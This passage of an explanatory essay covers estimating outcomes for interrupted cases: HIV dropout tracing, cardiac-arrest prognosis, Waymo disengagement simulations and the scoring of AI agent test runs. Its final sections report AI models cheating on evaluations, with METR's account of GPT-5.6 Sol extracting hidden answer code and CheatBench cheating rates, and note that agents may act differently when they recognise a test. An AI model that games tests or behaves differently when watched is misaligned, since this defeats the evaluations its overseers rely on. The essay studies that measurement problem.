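Statisticians call this design double sampling. *Combining Double Sampling and Bounds to Address Nonignorable Missing Outcomes* (Coppock, Gerber and colleagues, 2017) traces it to Jerzy Neyman in 1938. In 1946, Hansen and Hurwitz proposed it for postal surveys, with interviewers visiting a random sample of the people who hadn't replied.

Frangakis and Rubin (2001), in *Addressing an Idiosyncrasy in Estimating Survival Curves Using Double Sampling*, adapted the design to survival curves. Their method estimates the hazard separately for people who stayed in a study and, from a traced sample, for people who dropped out. It then averages the two hazards, weighted by group size. The analyst needs no assumption about how the two groups differ in survival (see the instructions for their program, *Software for Estimating Survival Curve with Double-Sampling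 Data*). The program does assume that people who entered the study at different times are not very different.

HIV programmes in Africa particularly need this method, because many patients stop attending and their clinics often don't hear whether they have died. Holmes, Sikazwe and colleagues (2018), in *Estimated mortality on HIV treatment*, studied 165,464 adults in four provinces of Zambia. The clinics had lost touch with 28,111 of them, or 17%. The researchers randomly selected 2,892 of these lost patients, and health workers tried to trace them through records, by telephone and in person. They found out whether 2,163 were alive. An estimated 17% of the lost patients had died. Accounting for these deaths raised estimated two-year mortality from 1.9% to 7.0%, with an interval of 5.7% to 8.4%.

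The analyst also has to weight the deaths that tracing finds, because the traced patients stand in for dropouts who were not traced. *Sampling-Based Approaches to Improve Estimation of Mortality among Patient Dropouts* (Yiannoutsos, An and colleagues, 2008) covers 8,977 patients in western Kenya, of whom 3,624 counted as dropouts. Outreach workers looked for 1,143 of the dropouts and found 621. Estimated one-year mortality was 1.7% using only the deaths that clinics learned of routinely, 2.8% after adding the deaths that outreach workers found, and 9.9% using Frangakis and Rubin's method, which in effect lets each traced dropout represent about six. Adding the 15 failures from the invented audit to the 39 in the log and reporting 5.4% would be the same mistake as reporting 2.8% here, because the audited failures would be unweighted.

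Recorded information can also make the estimate more precise. *Discussion of the Frangakis and Rubin Article* (Robins, Rotnitzky and Bonetti, 2001) notes that the data in that article lacked the symptoms and laboratory results that American clinical studies often record. *Targeted maximum likelihood estimation for longitudinal two-stage designs with outcome subsampling* (Landsiedel, Petersen and van der Laan, 2026) develops estimators that use such histories. In its simulations, the better estimator often had 30% to 50% less variance than the usual weighted Kaplan–Meier estimate, and at best 73% less. The random sample still protects the estimate from bias if the histories omit something important.

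An audited q can go out of date. In *Overestimates of Survival after HAART*, another African tracing study, nearly 60% of the lost patients had died, compared with 17% in Zambia. *Correcting Mortality for Loss to Follow-Up* finds, across 15 studies, that the more patients a programme loses, the lower the death rate among them. Similarly, if reviewers become stricter, the stops they add may be less often necessary, so an operator can't assume that an old q applies to a new stopping policy. q may also drift without a policy change. *Correcting for Mortality Among Patients Lost to Follow Up on Antiretroviral Therapy* found that mortality among lost patients in South Africa increased over time, and warns against relying on a single tracing study.

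### When part of the audit fails

The Zambian health workers never learned what happened to a quarter of the patients they looked for. Holmes and colleagues found no differences in recorded characteristics between these patients and those the workers traced, but the two groups could still have differed in their risk of death. The problem was worse in Kenya, where outreach workers did not choose at random whom to look for and found only 54% of the people they sought.

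People who are hard to find may be more likely to have died. Yiannoutsos and colleagues cite research from Côte d'Ivoire in which estimated one-year mortality rose from 10.5% to 12.9% to 19.6% as investigators accounted for 59%, 64% and 81% of dropouts. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the estimates were unweighted. They would have tended to rise as investigators found more deaths, even if the last people found had been no more likely to have died than the first.

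Coppock and colleagues suggest applying worst-case bounds only to the audited cases that remain unresolved. Suppose that, of the 50 audited tasks, 15 fail, 25 finish and 10 can't run because they need a website that has since changed. The value of q is then between 15/50 and 25/50, so the uninterrupted rate is between 9.9% and 13.9%, before sampling error. The width of the range is

**share interrupted × share of the audit unresolved**

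The range is 20% × 20%, or 4 percentage points, compared with 20 points without an audit. The same calculation for Zambia, ignoring the sampling weights, gives a range of about 4 points for the share of patients who had died.

### Letting some cases continue at random

A patient lost to follow-up still has an outcome that the clinic could discover, but a stopped task has none, so someone has to create one. Instead of rebuilding the task afterwards, an operator could make the system ignore a random one in ten of the reviewers' stop commands. These tasks would continue in their real setting, and the operator would weight them as in an audit. This also provides comparison cases when a strict rule would otherwise stop every flagged task. If a random 25 of the 250 flagged tasks continue, each represents ten flagged tasks.

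However, if q is 30%, ignoring 50 stops would cause about 15 real failures that the reviewers would have prevented. That may be acceptable if the agent is drafting internal notes and someone can correct the mistakes, but not if it might delete a customer's only copy of their records. The customer hasn't agreed to be part of an experiment, and a more precise estimate of q wouldn't make up for losing the records.

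An operator could limit the experiment to stops where little is at stake. Suppose 80 of the 200 stops are of this kind, and the experiment shows that 10% of them, or 8 tasks, would have failed. The outcomes of the other 120 remain unknown, so the failure rate without interruptions is between 4.7% and 16.7%. Applying the 10% to the dangerous stops would require assuming that they would fail at the same rate, which is probably a bad assumption.

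Randomising the withdrawal of life support is very hard to defend. A researcher would have to overrule some families and doctors by lot, and keep patients on machines against what may have been their wishes. Graham (2020), in *Burying our mistakes*, argues for longer treatment on other grounds. When the prognosis after a severe brain injury is uncertain and the patient's wishes are unknown, Graham thinks doctors should treat aggressively at first and withdraw treatment once it is clear that the patient won't recover to an acceptable level. This policy would also reveal more outcomes. But during the wait, a patient may become stable enough to survive without life support in a condition that they would have found unacceptable.

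### Asking experts about patients who died

If nobody can continue the cases, researchers can ask experts how they would have ended. In *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025) did this for patients whose outcome was uncertain. They studied 2,391 patients who were comatose after doctors had restarted their hearts. Of these, 620 had a good outcome, meaning they regained consciousness and left hospital alive, and 340 had a poor outcome, meaning brain death or discharge while still unresponsive. The other 1,431 died after doctors limited or withdrew life support, or from organ failure or another cardiac arrest. Elmer and colleagues also treated the outcome as uncertain for patients who died from organ failure or another arrest, because doctors may have held back some treatments from them.

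The share of good outcomes depends heavily on how one counts the 1,431:

| Treatment of the uncertain cases | Calculation | Good outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| All count as poor | 620/2,391 | 25.9% |
| They drop out of the count | 620/960 | 64.6% |
| All count as good | 2,051/2,391 | 85.8% |

Elmer and colleagues consider the range from 26% to 86% too wide to be useful. To narrow it, they recruited 38 international experts, who met by video in groups of three or four. For each of the 1,431 uncertain cases, the experts saw a structured summary with the original brain scans and EEG recordings, and could ask for more details from the medical record. Each expert then independently estimated the chance of a good outcome if life support had continued, on a seven-level scale from "no chance" to "more likely than not". The reviews took 1,032 expert-hours.

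In 518 cases, every expert put the chance of recovery below 1%. In the other 913, at least one expert put it at 1% or more. Counting only the 518 as certain poor outcomes lowers the upper bound from 85.8% to (620 + 913)/2,391, or 64.1%. Dropping the uncertain cases gives 64.6%, which is correct only if 924 of those patients would have recovered. So if the experts were right about the 518, 64.6% is too high even if all the other 913 patients would have recovered.

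Recovery on that scale is very unlikely, because the median estimate was below 1% and a patient was counted among the 913 if even one expert put the chance at 1% or more. In the published counts, the highest estimate was between 1% and 5% for 470 of these patients, between 5% and 10% for 240, and at least 10% for 203. If the true chance was at the top of each range, with 1% for the 518 and certain recovery for the 203, there would be about 256 more expected recoveries, and the share of good outcomes would be about 37%. The resulting range of 26% to 37% is much more useful than the original one, but it holds only if the most optimistic expert in each group was not too pessimistic.

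That is open to doubt because the experts knew that the patients had died, which may have made recovery seem less likely in hindsight. They had also trained in hospitals where doctors withdraw treatment from patients who look hopeless, so they had rarely seen what happens when such patients stay on treatment. Experts at the hospital that had treated the patients gave lower estimates than outside experts did.

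The experts also disagreed a lot. In 686 cases, they split over whether the chance was below 1%, and in 271 cases their answers were at least three levels apart. Elmer and colleagues warn that an average may be meaningless if experts reason from fundamentally different views. Using the most optimistic answer avoids averaging, but the result then depends on the size of the panel, because a fourth or fifth expert can raise the count of 913 but not lower it.

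Two checks of the experts' estimates had good results. Experts reviewed 34 cases again at least a year later, without being told they were repeats, and the median change was zero levels. This shows that they were consistent, though they could have been consistently wrong. The researchers also included 30 patients who had recovered, without telling the experts the outcome. The median answer was that recovery was "more likely than not", and no expert put the chance of recovery at 25% or less. But the experts saw these patients' information up to discharge, which may well have included signs of recovery, so this test was probably easy. Checking the estimates below 1% would be much harder. Even if doctors continued treatment for 300 such patients and none recovered, the 95% upper limit on the chance of recovery would still be about 1%.

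An agent's operator can check experts' predictions by rerunning a random sample of the stopped tasks. Suppose experts read the logs of all 200 stopped tasks and predict that 80 would fail. In a random audit of 50, they predict 20 failures, but 15 occur, and the only errors are five false alarms. Each audited task represents four stopped tasks, so the operator subtracts 5 × 4 = 20 from the 80 and gets 60 failures, or a q of 30%. The prediction errors vary less than the outcomes, so the standard error is about a third smaller than it would be from the audit alone. Random selection also lets the audit correct for experts who consistently predict too many or too few failures.

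### When a continued case is not a faithful copy

All of this assumes that a continued case ends as the original would have. Coppock and colleagues call the corresponding assumption in surveys "outcome stability", meaning that a person would give the same answer in the first round and in the follow-up. This assumption can fail if the follow-up uses a different method, involves payment for taking part or comes much later.

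For an agent, the most obvious difference between a test copy and the real case is the environment. The copy may have no real customers to reply to a misleading email and no other programs changing the same files. As a result, some failures can't happen in the copy, and others happen only because a service is missing. Simulated continuations of driving have a similar weakness.

The rerun may also have lost part of the original state, such as the agent's working notes, half-edited files and open connections. If the operator restarts the task from the beginning, the agent may never reach the situation that alarmed the reviewer. The audit then measures the failure rate for that kind of job, which is probably lower than the rate for runs that had already started to go wrong. If the operator saves the full state at every stop, the rerun can continue from there, although a password may have expired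 in the meantime.

The agent's behaviour may change too. It might work more carefully if it recognises a test, or take more risks if it detects that no one can intervene. An agent that normally asks a person for help will also do worse if nobody answers. Similarly, in medicine, some researchers study patients in countries where doctors rarely or never withdraw life support, but Elmer and colleagues note that doctors there may still treat apparently hopeless patients less intensively. The outcomes of patients treated this way don't show what full treatment would have achieved.

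An operator can test the copy by rerunning tasks that nobody stopped, since the log contains their outcomes. Of the 800 such tasks, 4.9% failed, so a random 200 should produce about 10 failures. If only two or three fail, some failures probably don't show up in the copy. About 10 failures would be reassuring but wouldn't prove that the copy is accurate for stopped tasks, because reviewers may be especially likely to stop tasks that affect real customers, which are the hardest to copy.

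Auditing more tasks doesn't correct the error that arises when reruns reproduce the original conditions poorly. If the reruns reveal only two of every three failures, an audited q of 30% means a true q of 45%, and the uninterrupted failure rate is 12.9% instead of 9.9%. Auditing thousands of tasks would only narrow the interval around 9.9%, which is too low.

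## What do safety-driver takeovers reveal about self-driving cars?

Companies usually begin testing a self-driving car with a safety driver, who sits behind the wheel and takes over if something looks wrong. A disengagement happens when the automated mode ends during a drive because the safety driver takes control or the system switches itself off. The automated mode may come back on a minute later, so analysts usually count failures per mile instead of per case.

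### Why disengagements per mile is not a failure rate

Suppose two companies each test a car for 100,000 miles without a crash. One tells its safety drivers to take over at the slightest doubt, and they do so 100 times, preventing two crashes. The other company's drivers wait until they are alarmed, and they take over 20 times, preventing ten crashes. The first car has five times as many disengagements per mile, but the second would have crashed five times as often without its drivers.

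Sometimes the disengagement is itself the failure. In October 2021 a rounding error shut down the automated system in a test car run by Pony.ai, and the car hit a street sign within 2.5 seconds.

The count also depends on the reporting rule. California's former rule, in the California Code of Regulations, covered deactivations only when the technology failed or when safety required immediate action, such as a takeover by the test driver, so companies had to judge which takeovers were necessary for safety. Song, Chitturi and Noyce (2021), in *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences*, review earlier studies of the reports. Safety drivers initiated about half of the disengagements in a 2014 to 2016 sample from Waymo, Google's sister company, but 25% in a later study of several companies. The difference could mean that systems had become better at detecting their own faults, that drivers had become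 more relaxed, or that the companies differed.

Two of the reviewed studies found that between 0.5% and 0.8% of disengagements led to a crash. These figures describe what happened after a person took over, so they don't estimate q. Song and colleagues also analysed 168 crash reports themselves, where a disengagement led straight to a collision 68% of the time. That figure is much higher because the sample contains only crashes.

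Crash rates from supervised testing leave out the crashes that drivers prevented, so they can understate how often the automated system would crash on its own. From 2015 to 2019, Waymo reported 15 crashes per million test miles in California, and Cruise reported 67. Song and colleagues warn that neither figure reflects the true safety of the automated system.

### California drops the disengagement report

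California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) collected disengagement reports for more than a decade. The latest annual reports, published in February 2026, cover over 9 million test miles. The DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026) notes that the reports "are not designed for comparative analysis across companies". The reports also left out cars running under a deployment permit, which a company needs to offer a commercial service.

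The state adopted new rules on 28 April 2026 that end these reports. According to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), companies must now report:

- system failures after which a test driver took over
- immobilizations, in which a driverless car stops in a traffic lane and someone has to retrieve or drive it
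- hard braking on roads with a speed limit of at least 35 mph, for test vehicles only
- miles driven

The new monthly reports become mandatory 120 days after the regulations take effect, which would be in late August 2026 if they took effect on the day they were adopted.

The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that disengagement reports gave no meaningful insight into safety because they included precautionary and routine takeovers, although the old rule's wording was narrower. The DMV's *Order to Adopt* requires companies to report every system failure, meaning a malfunction that prevents the system from driving reliably. They must do so "irrespective of the results of simulations," so a company can't leave out a failure because its own simulation predicts no crash.

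The new count should be more consistent, but it may miss the takeovers that matter most for estimating how often the cars would fail if nobody intervened. If another car runs a red light and the safety driver brakes, the takeover might have prevented a serious crash even if nothing in the automated system malfunctioned. The public reports will therefore give less information than before about how often people intervene, and they still won't show what would have happened without the takeovers.

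### Simulating the seconds after a takeover

In *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, Schwall and colleagues (2020) tried to fill in the missing outcomes one at a time. They worked for Waymo and used its driving data from suburban Phoenix, Arizona. Waymo's cars drove 6.1 million miles there with safety drivers in 2019, and 65,000 miles with nobody behind the wheel between January 2019 and September 2020. The researchers counted every contact with another road user or object, however slight, including a pedestrian walking into a stationary car.

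For each disengagement, the simulation worked as follows:

1. Waymo gave its driving software the car's position, speed and acceleration just before the disengagement, together with the recorded sensor data, and simulated how the car would have continued.
2. It compared the simulated path with the recorded paths of everyone else nearby. If they never overlapped, the disengagement counted as harmless.
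3. If they did overlap, Waymo replaced the other road user's recorded movements with those from a model of how people brake or swerve to avoid a collision.
4. If the two still touched, Waymo estimated the severity from the type of object, the speed and the angle of impact.

The third step prevents some false alarms. Suppose the car starts slowing for a pedestrian on the pavement, but the safety driver sees that the pedestrian isn't going to cross, takes over and speeds up again. The car behind never needs to brake. If the simulated Waymo car keeps slowing while the car behind follows its recorded path, the two will collide in the simulation, although a real driver in the car behind would probably have braked.

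Waymo ran the software version that was in the car at the time. A later version would have been a poor choice because engineers had already used the 2019 disengagements to improve it.

There were 20 real contacts, and another 27 disengagements led to contact in simulation. Two of the real contacts happened after the safety driver had taken over, and the simulation indicated that they would have been worse without the takeover. Schwall and colleagues count those two by their simulated outcomes, so they report 18 actual and 29 simulated contacts, for the same total of 47. The observed rate is 3.2 contacts per million miles, and the estimated rate without takeovers is 7.6. If the simulation is right, safety drivers prevented 27 of the 47 contacts, or 57%.

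### Which crashes did the safety drivers prevent?

The simulated contacts differ in kind from the actual ones:

| Kind of contact | Actual | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Rear-end | 14 | 2 |
| Angled (crossing or turning) | 1 | 14 |
| Sideswipe in the same direction | 1 | 9 |
| Head-on | 0 | 1 |
| Another vehicle reversing | 1 | 1 |
| Pedestrian or cyclist hitting the car | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 18 | 29 |

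In all 14 actual rear-end contacts, another vehicle hit the Waymo car from behind, and in eight of them the Waymo car was standing still. A safety driver can do little to prevent such a collision, but an alert one may have time to brake or steer away when a vehicle pulls out from a side road. The takeovers therefore removed most of the angled contacts from the record and left nearly all the rear-end ones.

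Angled crashes are more dangerous than rear-end crashes. On comparable American city roads, angled crashes account for 27% of police-reported crashes and 24% of fatal ones, while rear-end crashes account for 34% of police-reported crashes and 5% of fatal ones. Four of the 18 actual contacts were severe enough to carry a meaningful risk of injury, compared with 13 of the 29 simulated ones. An engineer who studied only the actual contacts might conclude that the car's main problem was other drivers hitting it from behind.

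Four of the angled contacts followed one pattern. In each, the Waymo car slowed for a right turn, another driver tried to pass it on the right, and the safety driver took over before the paths crossed. No contact of this kind happened on the road, so the pattern appeared only in the simulation.

### How far can the simulation be trusted?

Schwall and colleagues report that more than 99.9% of disengagements led to no simulated contact. Since the 29 simulated contacts were less than 0.1% of the total, there were more than 29,000 disengagements. Worst-case bounds are too wide to be useful here, because the number of contacts without takeovers could be anywhere from 20 to more than 29,000. The upper figure would mean one contact every 210 miles.

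Small errors in the simulation of those 29,000 disengagements could greatly change the estimate of 47. If the simulation wrongly cleared one in a thousand, it missed about 29 contacts, which would double the simulated total to 58 and raise the overall rate from 7.6 to about 12 per million miles. To show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below one in a thousand, Waymo would need about 3,000 cleared disengagements for which it knew what would have happened without the takeover, with no errors among them. Public-road driving can't provide those outcomes because the safety driver did take over.

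An error rate of one in a thousand understates how wrong the simulation would have to be, though, because most disengagements have nothing to do with safety. If 1% of them were safety-related, there were about 290 in which a contact was at all likely. Missing 29 contacts would then mean that the simulation was wrong in one of every nine safety-related disengagements for which it predicted no contact. That would be a serious flaw in the model, but it is possible.

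The procedure may be biased towards missing contacts. Waymo modelled other people's reactions only when the paths overlapped, so the modelling could remove a contact but never add one. For example, a cyclist might see the safety driver brake hard and hurry across in front of the car. The recorded cyclist is then out of the way when the simulated car arrives. If the car had kept going, the cyclist might have hesitated in its path.

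The model of other road users also gave a single response in each situation, although real people differ in how quickly they notice danger. If the modelled driver brakes in time in 100 similar close calls, but 5% of real drivers would have been looking away, the simulation misses five contacts. It overcounts contacts when the modelled driver fails to stop but some real drivers would have stopped. Close calls are much more common than collisions, so allowing for the variety of real drivers would probably raise the total. Schwall and colleagues say that a range of responses could be modelled, but that they chose a single response for transparency and simplicity.

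Some cases needed individual judgement. The simulated head-on collision involved someone driving the wrong way late at night. Waymo assumed this driver was too impaired or tired to react, which produced an impact at 29 mph, but a more alert driver might have swerved.

Waymo did the analysis alone, and outsiders could not repeat it because the behaviour models were proprietary. The company also had a commercial interest in the result and said it hoped to increase public confidence. But the simulation more than doubled Waymo's count of contacts, and the paper includes diagrams of the eight most severe events. This suggests a sincere attempt, but it doesn't show that the model was accurate.

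The driverless miles in the same paper are too few to check the two rates. The cars had one contact in 65,000 miles, while rates of 3.2 and 7.6 per million miles predict 0.2 and 0.5 contacts over that distance. Waymo had also extended the driverless period to September 2020 to include that contact.

### Taking the safety driver out

Without a safety driver, nobody in the car can prevent a crash, so the observed crash rate needs no correction for takeovers. The difficulty then is driving enough miles and comparing the rate fairly with that of human drivers.

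Waymo (2023) reported two collisions serious enough for a police report in its first million driverless miles. The 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from 0.2 to 7.2 per million miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives a human rate of 4.06 per million miles in a later study. That is well inside the interval, so a million miles was too few to tell whether the cars were safer than people.

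That later study, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund. It compares about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024 with 222 billion miles that people drove in the same places. Waymo's cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile and 81% fewer injury crashes. The overall reduction was 76% in Phoenix and 71% in Los Angeles but only 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than the human rate.

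The result depends on which crashes a person would have reported to the police. Self-driving companies had to report even trivial contacts, so the researchers read the reports of 736 crashes across all companies and judged that only 22% were likely to be police-reportable. They counted 64 such crashes for Waymo's driverless cars. At the human rate there would have been about 203, so Waymo's advantage would disappear only if the researchers had wrongly excluded about 140 of its crashes, which seems unlikely. They left another 25 Waymo crashes out of the rate because a person was supervising the car.

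Waymo publishes its own comparison with human drivers, covering 220.6 million driverless miles up to March 2026. The human benchmark uses police records from the same counties, excludes freeways and gives more weight to the areas where Waymo drives most.

| Outcome, per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.71 | 3.91 | 82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.30 | 1.68 | 82% |
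| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.23 | 94% |

An update to June 2026 extends this to over 270 million miles, according to Waymo, with the reduction in injury crashes still at 82%.

The injury benchmark includes a correction for the estimated 32% of human injury crashes that never reach the police. If Waymo made this correction by dividing by 0.68, the uncorrected benchmark would be about 2.7 and the reduction 73%. The correction matters, but most of the difference remains without it. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* also notes that robotaxis often drive empty between rides. Empty cars have no occupants to injure, which lowers the injury rate even if the cars drive no better. Airbag deployments should be less affected by this, and their reduction is just as large.

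The figures for the worst crashes are less certain. Waymo had about three crashes with a serious injury or death, compared with about 50 expected from the human benchmark. Clubic notes that there are still too few miles to analyse fatal crashes separately.

Critics also object to the comparison group. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports the argument that average human driving includes old cars and distracted drivers, so the comparison may mostly show the benefits of automatic emergency braking. Waymo replies that it wants to measure its effect on roads as they are now. That is a reasonable aim, but a city deciding between robotaxis and modern cars with good emergency braking needs to compare those two directly.

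The driverless data also provide a rough check on the 2020 simulation. The simulation gave a total of eight airbag crashes in 6.2 million miles (1.3 per million), including three that actually happened. Driverless cars in Phoenix have since had 0.32 per million, against a human benchmark of 1.38. If the simulation was right, the 2019 cars without safety drivers would have been about as likely as human drivers to be in an airbag crash, and they looked much safer only because safety drivers took over. The later fall could be due to better software or to a simulation that was too pessimistic. The area and the streets also changed.

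The pattern of crashes has changed less than one might expect. In the data to March 2026, driverless cars were in 73 front-to-rear injury crashes, compared with 139 predicted by the human benchmark, and 13 injury crashes at intersections, compared with 340. This pattern looks more like the actual contacts of 2019 than the simulated ones. Waymo used the safety drivers' takeovers to improve its software, which may have learned to do what they were doing at intersections.

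### What remote assistance still interrupts

A driverless car can still get help from people elsewhere, so the crash rates above describe cars with this support in place. California's rules distinguish a remote driver, who steers and brakes in real time, from a remote assistant, who gives the car advice or a new goal, or alerts it that it should stop safely. Without remote help, some cars might sit in the road for longer or attempt something dangerous.

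A self-driving car may also interrupt its own trip, for example by stopping at a junction it can't interpret. It then has neither crashed nor finished the trip. During a large power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo cars stopped in the road because the traffic lights had gone out. In an earlier letter, the city's transportation authority described unplanned stops by self-driving cars that blocked traffic for minutes to hours. Phil Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, complains in Infobae that company dashboards can make such incidents look less serious.

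Crash rates don't count these stops as failures. That is fine for measuring injuries, but it overstates how well the car can drive on its own. California's immobilization reports should help, because they record how long each car was stuck and how it got moving again. They may still omit brief stops that end with a remote assistant's advice, since a car counts as immobilized only if someone has to retrieve or drive it.

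### Robotaxis with a safety monitor

Some robotaxis carry both paying passengers and a safety monitor. Tesla's Austin service, for example, opened in 2025 with an employee on board who could stop the car. Its crash rate is an observed rate, like the 3.2 contacts per million miles in Waymo's 2019 testing, and isn't directly comparable to the rate for cars with nobody on board to intervene.

Even the observed crash rate is hard to establish. Companies must report crashes to the federal government, but IIHS notes that they don't have to report their mileage or whether a person was supervising. Only Waymo voluntarily reports its driverless mileage, so IIHS concludes that nobody can know how often other companies' vehicles crash. California's new mileage reports, which separate testing with and without a driver, will provide some of the missing data, but not for services in Texas.

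Analysts also need to count crashes that happen just after a takeover. In Song and colleagues' sample, 24% of the crashes involved a disengagement. Counting only crashes with the automated mode on at impact could exclude many of these and make a supervised service look safer than it was.

With good mileage data, a comparison could still show that a monitored service's automated system is less safe than a driverless one. This would follow if the monitored service crashed more often per mile on similar roads, provided that its monitors didn't cause crashes themselves. If it crashed less often, either system could be the safer one, because the monitors may have prevented some crashes. Suppose a monitored service had 0.5 police-reportable crashes per million miles, compared with 1.28 for Waymo's driverless cars in the IIHS study. If its monitors prevented one crash every million miles, its rate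 without them would be 1.5, which is higher than Waymo's. Waymo estimated from simulations that its safety drivers in 2019 prevented more than four contacts per million miles, although many of those would have been too minor for a police report.

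## How should tests count AI agent runs that were cut short or disqualified?

Most tests of AI agents have no person standing by to take over, but many runs still end without a valid result. An agent may run out of time or money, a server may crash, or the testers may disqualify a run because the agent broke the rules. The simplest policy is to score all of these runs as failures, but that is correct for only some of them.

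### How a test run can end

| How the run ends | How to count it |
|---|---|
| The agent reaches a limit that belongs to the task | Failure by definition |
| The agent reaches a limit that the testers set to save money | Right-censoring |
| A server or the testing software crashes | Right-censoring, often unrelated to how the run was going |
| The model provider's content filter blocks a message | Right-censoring, probably related to the task's content |
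| The testers disqualify the run for breaking the rules | Failure under the rules, but whether the agent could have succeeded honestly is unknown |
| The record of the outcome is missing | Unknown fate |

A limit is part of the task if exceeding it would defeat the task's purpose. An agent that takes three hours to repair a website has failed a customer who needed it within one. But if testers end every run at $3 because they can't afford more, they know only that the agent had not succeeded by then. They also have no runs that continued past $3 to compare with the ones they stopped. The runs that finished for less are a poor guide to how the stopped runs would have ended, because stuck agents usually spend more than agents that are making progress.

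Testers can raise a budget cap to see whether the runs it cut short would have succeeded. Benkraouda, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Reveree*, tested agents on puzzles that require working out what a program does without its source code. Few of the failed runs succeeded with a larger budget, and the researchers conclude that the agents lacked skill more than resources. Counting runs that exhaust the budget as failures is therefore a fair approximation in this case, at least up to the larger budget. Dropping them would understate the agents' failure rate.

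Whether a run hits a time limit also depends on the equipment. METR doesn't report how long agents take because the time varies greatly with the company running the model (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). The same agent could finish within a one-hour limit on a fast server but not on a slow one. *Beyond Token Savings* (2026), a study of ways to shorten an agent's working record, separates runs that ran out of time from those that ran out of steps, which shows a difference between models that a single failure rate would hide. On a set of software repairs, the model GLM often ran out of time under some of these methods, while Devstral often ran out of steps under others.

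If a crash has nothing to do with the agent, the testers can run the task again. In *Morpheus.AI* (2026), a study of agents that build virtual models of living tissue, the researchers restarted a run with an empty workspace and the full four hours when the testing equipment or the model provider failed. They counted time-outs, invalid files and failed simulations as results. Only 4 of the 225 runs with the model GPT-6.1 Sol reached the time limit, so a different rule for time-outs would have changed its failure rate by less than two percentage points.

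Rerunning crashed attempts can still bias the result if crashes are frequent. Suppose half of an agent's attempts at a task take one hour and succeed, and the other half take five hours and fail. If the server has a 10% chance of crashing in any hour, 90% of the short attempts will finish, but only 59% of the long ones will. Testers who rerun every crashed attempt until one finishes will record a success rate of 60% instead of 50%. Weighting each finished attempt by one divided by its chance of avoiding a crash would correct the bias.

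### METR's three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR's 50% time horizon, the length of task in human working time that a model completes half the time, doesn't depend on how long the agent itself works. METR gives a model six attempts at each task and fits a curve to the results. If t is the time a skilled person needs and h is the horizon, the curve is

**chance of success = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)**

where β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is 50%. The human times are themselves uncertain, and ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, finds that taking failed human attempts into account raises the horizons by 28% to 47%.

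METR (2026) reported in June that it could not get a reliable horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, largely because the model cheated so often. Cheating here means exploiting bugs in the test or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The result depended heavily on how METR scored these attempts:

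| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| They count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| They count as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |
| They drop out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |

Suppose an agent makes ten attempts at a 20-hour task. It succeeds honestly in two, fails honestly in two and cheats in six. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure, 80% if it counts as success, and 50% if the cheating attempts are excluded. The same three choices gave failure rates of 23.9%, 3.9% and 4.9% for the 1,000 invented tasks.

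The scores of 11.3 and 270 hours work like worst-case bounds on what the model could have done honestly. The lower score assumes that none of the attempts where the model cheated would have succeeded without cheating, and the higher score assumes that all of them would have.

These assumptions bound the success rate on each task but not the horizon, because more successes can lower a fitted horizon. In a March 2026 note, METR altered the data for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 so that the model succeeded at every task under 15 minutes. Its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 because the fitted curve became steeper and crossed 50% at a shorter task length. The true horizon for honest work by GPT-5.6 Sol could therefore lie outside the range, but this seems unlikely because the range is so wide.

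Discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data for several informative long tasks. To find where success falls to 50%, testers need tasks that the model often fails, and for a strong model those are mostly the long ones. Only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*, and METR notes that none takes more than 30 hours. The 71-hour estimate therefore extrapolates to more than twice the length of the longest task. The upper end of its interval, 11,400 hours, is over five years of full-time work.

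The 71-hour figure also assumes that, without cheating, the model would have succeeded on those attempts as often as it did on honest attempts at tasks of similar length. If the model cheats mainly when it is stuck, the figure is too high. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR has since added much longer tasks. These should make the curve more reliable for long tasks, but agents may cheat on them too.

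These runs are only partly comparable to stopped cases, because nobody cut them short. METR knows what the model did, and its standard rule deliberately counts cheating as failure. That rule is sensible, because a customer who asks for a working program gains nothing from an agent that copies the test's expected answer. As a measure of how often the model completes a task within the rules, 11.3 hours is an ordinary estimate, not a lower limit. It may be too high, because any cheating that reviewers missed still counts as success.

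Testers could fix the loopholes and run the tasks again to investigate what the model could have done without cheating, much like an audit of stopped cases. Clearer instructions might also help, since METR believes that the wording of prompts and tasks affects how often models cheat. METR considers none of the three scores a robust measurement. It relies on the long-term trend and on other test results, which OpenAI supplied, to judge that GPT-5.6 Sol is not significantly ahead of other leading models.

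Comparing models is even harder, because some cheat much more than others. On CheatBench, a test from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, the probability of cheating ranges from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'*. If testers disqualified runs at those rates, the worst-case range for honest success would be 11 percentage points wide for Claude Opus 5.5 and 78 for Grok. Dropping the disqualified runs would mean comparing the two models on different mixtures of tasks.

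### Survival curves for agents

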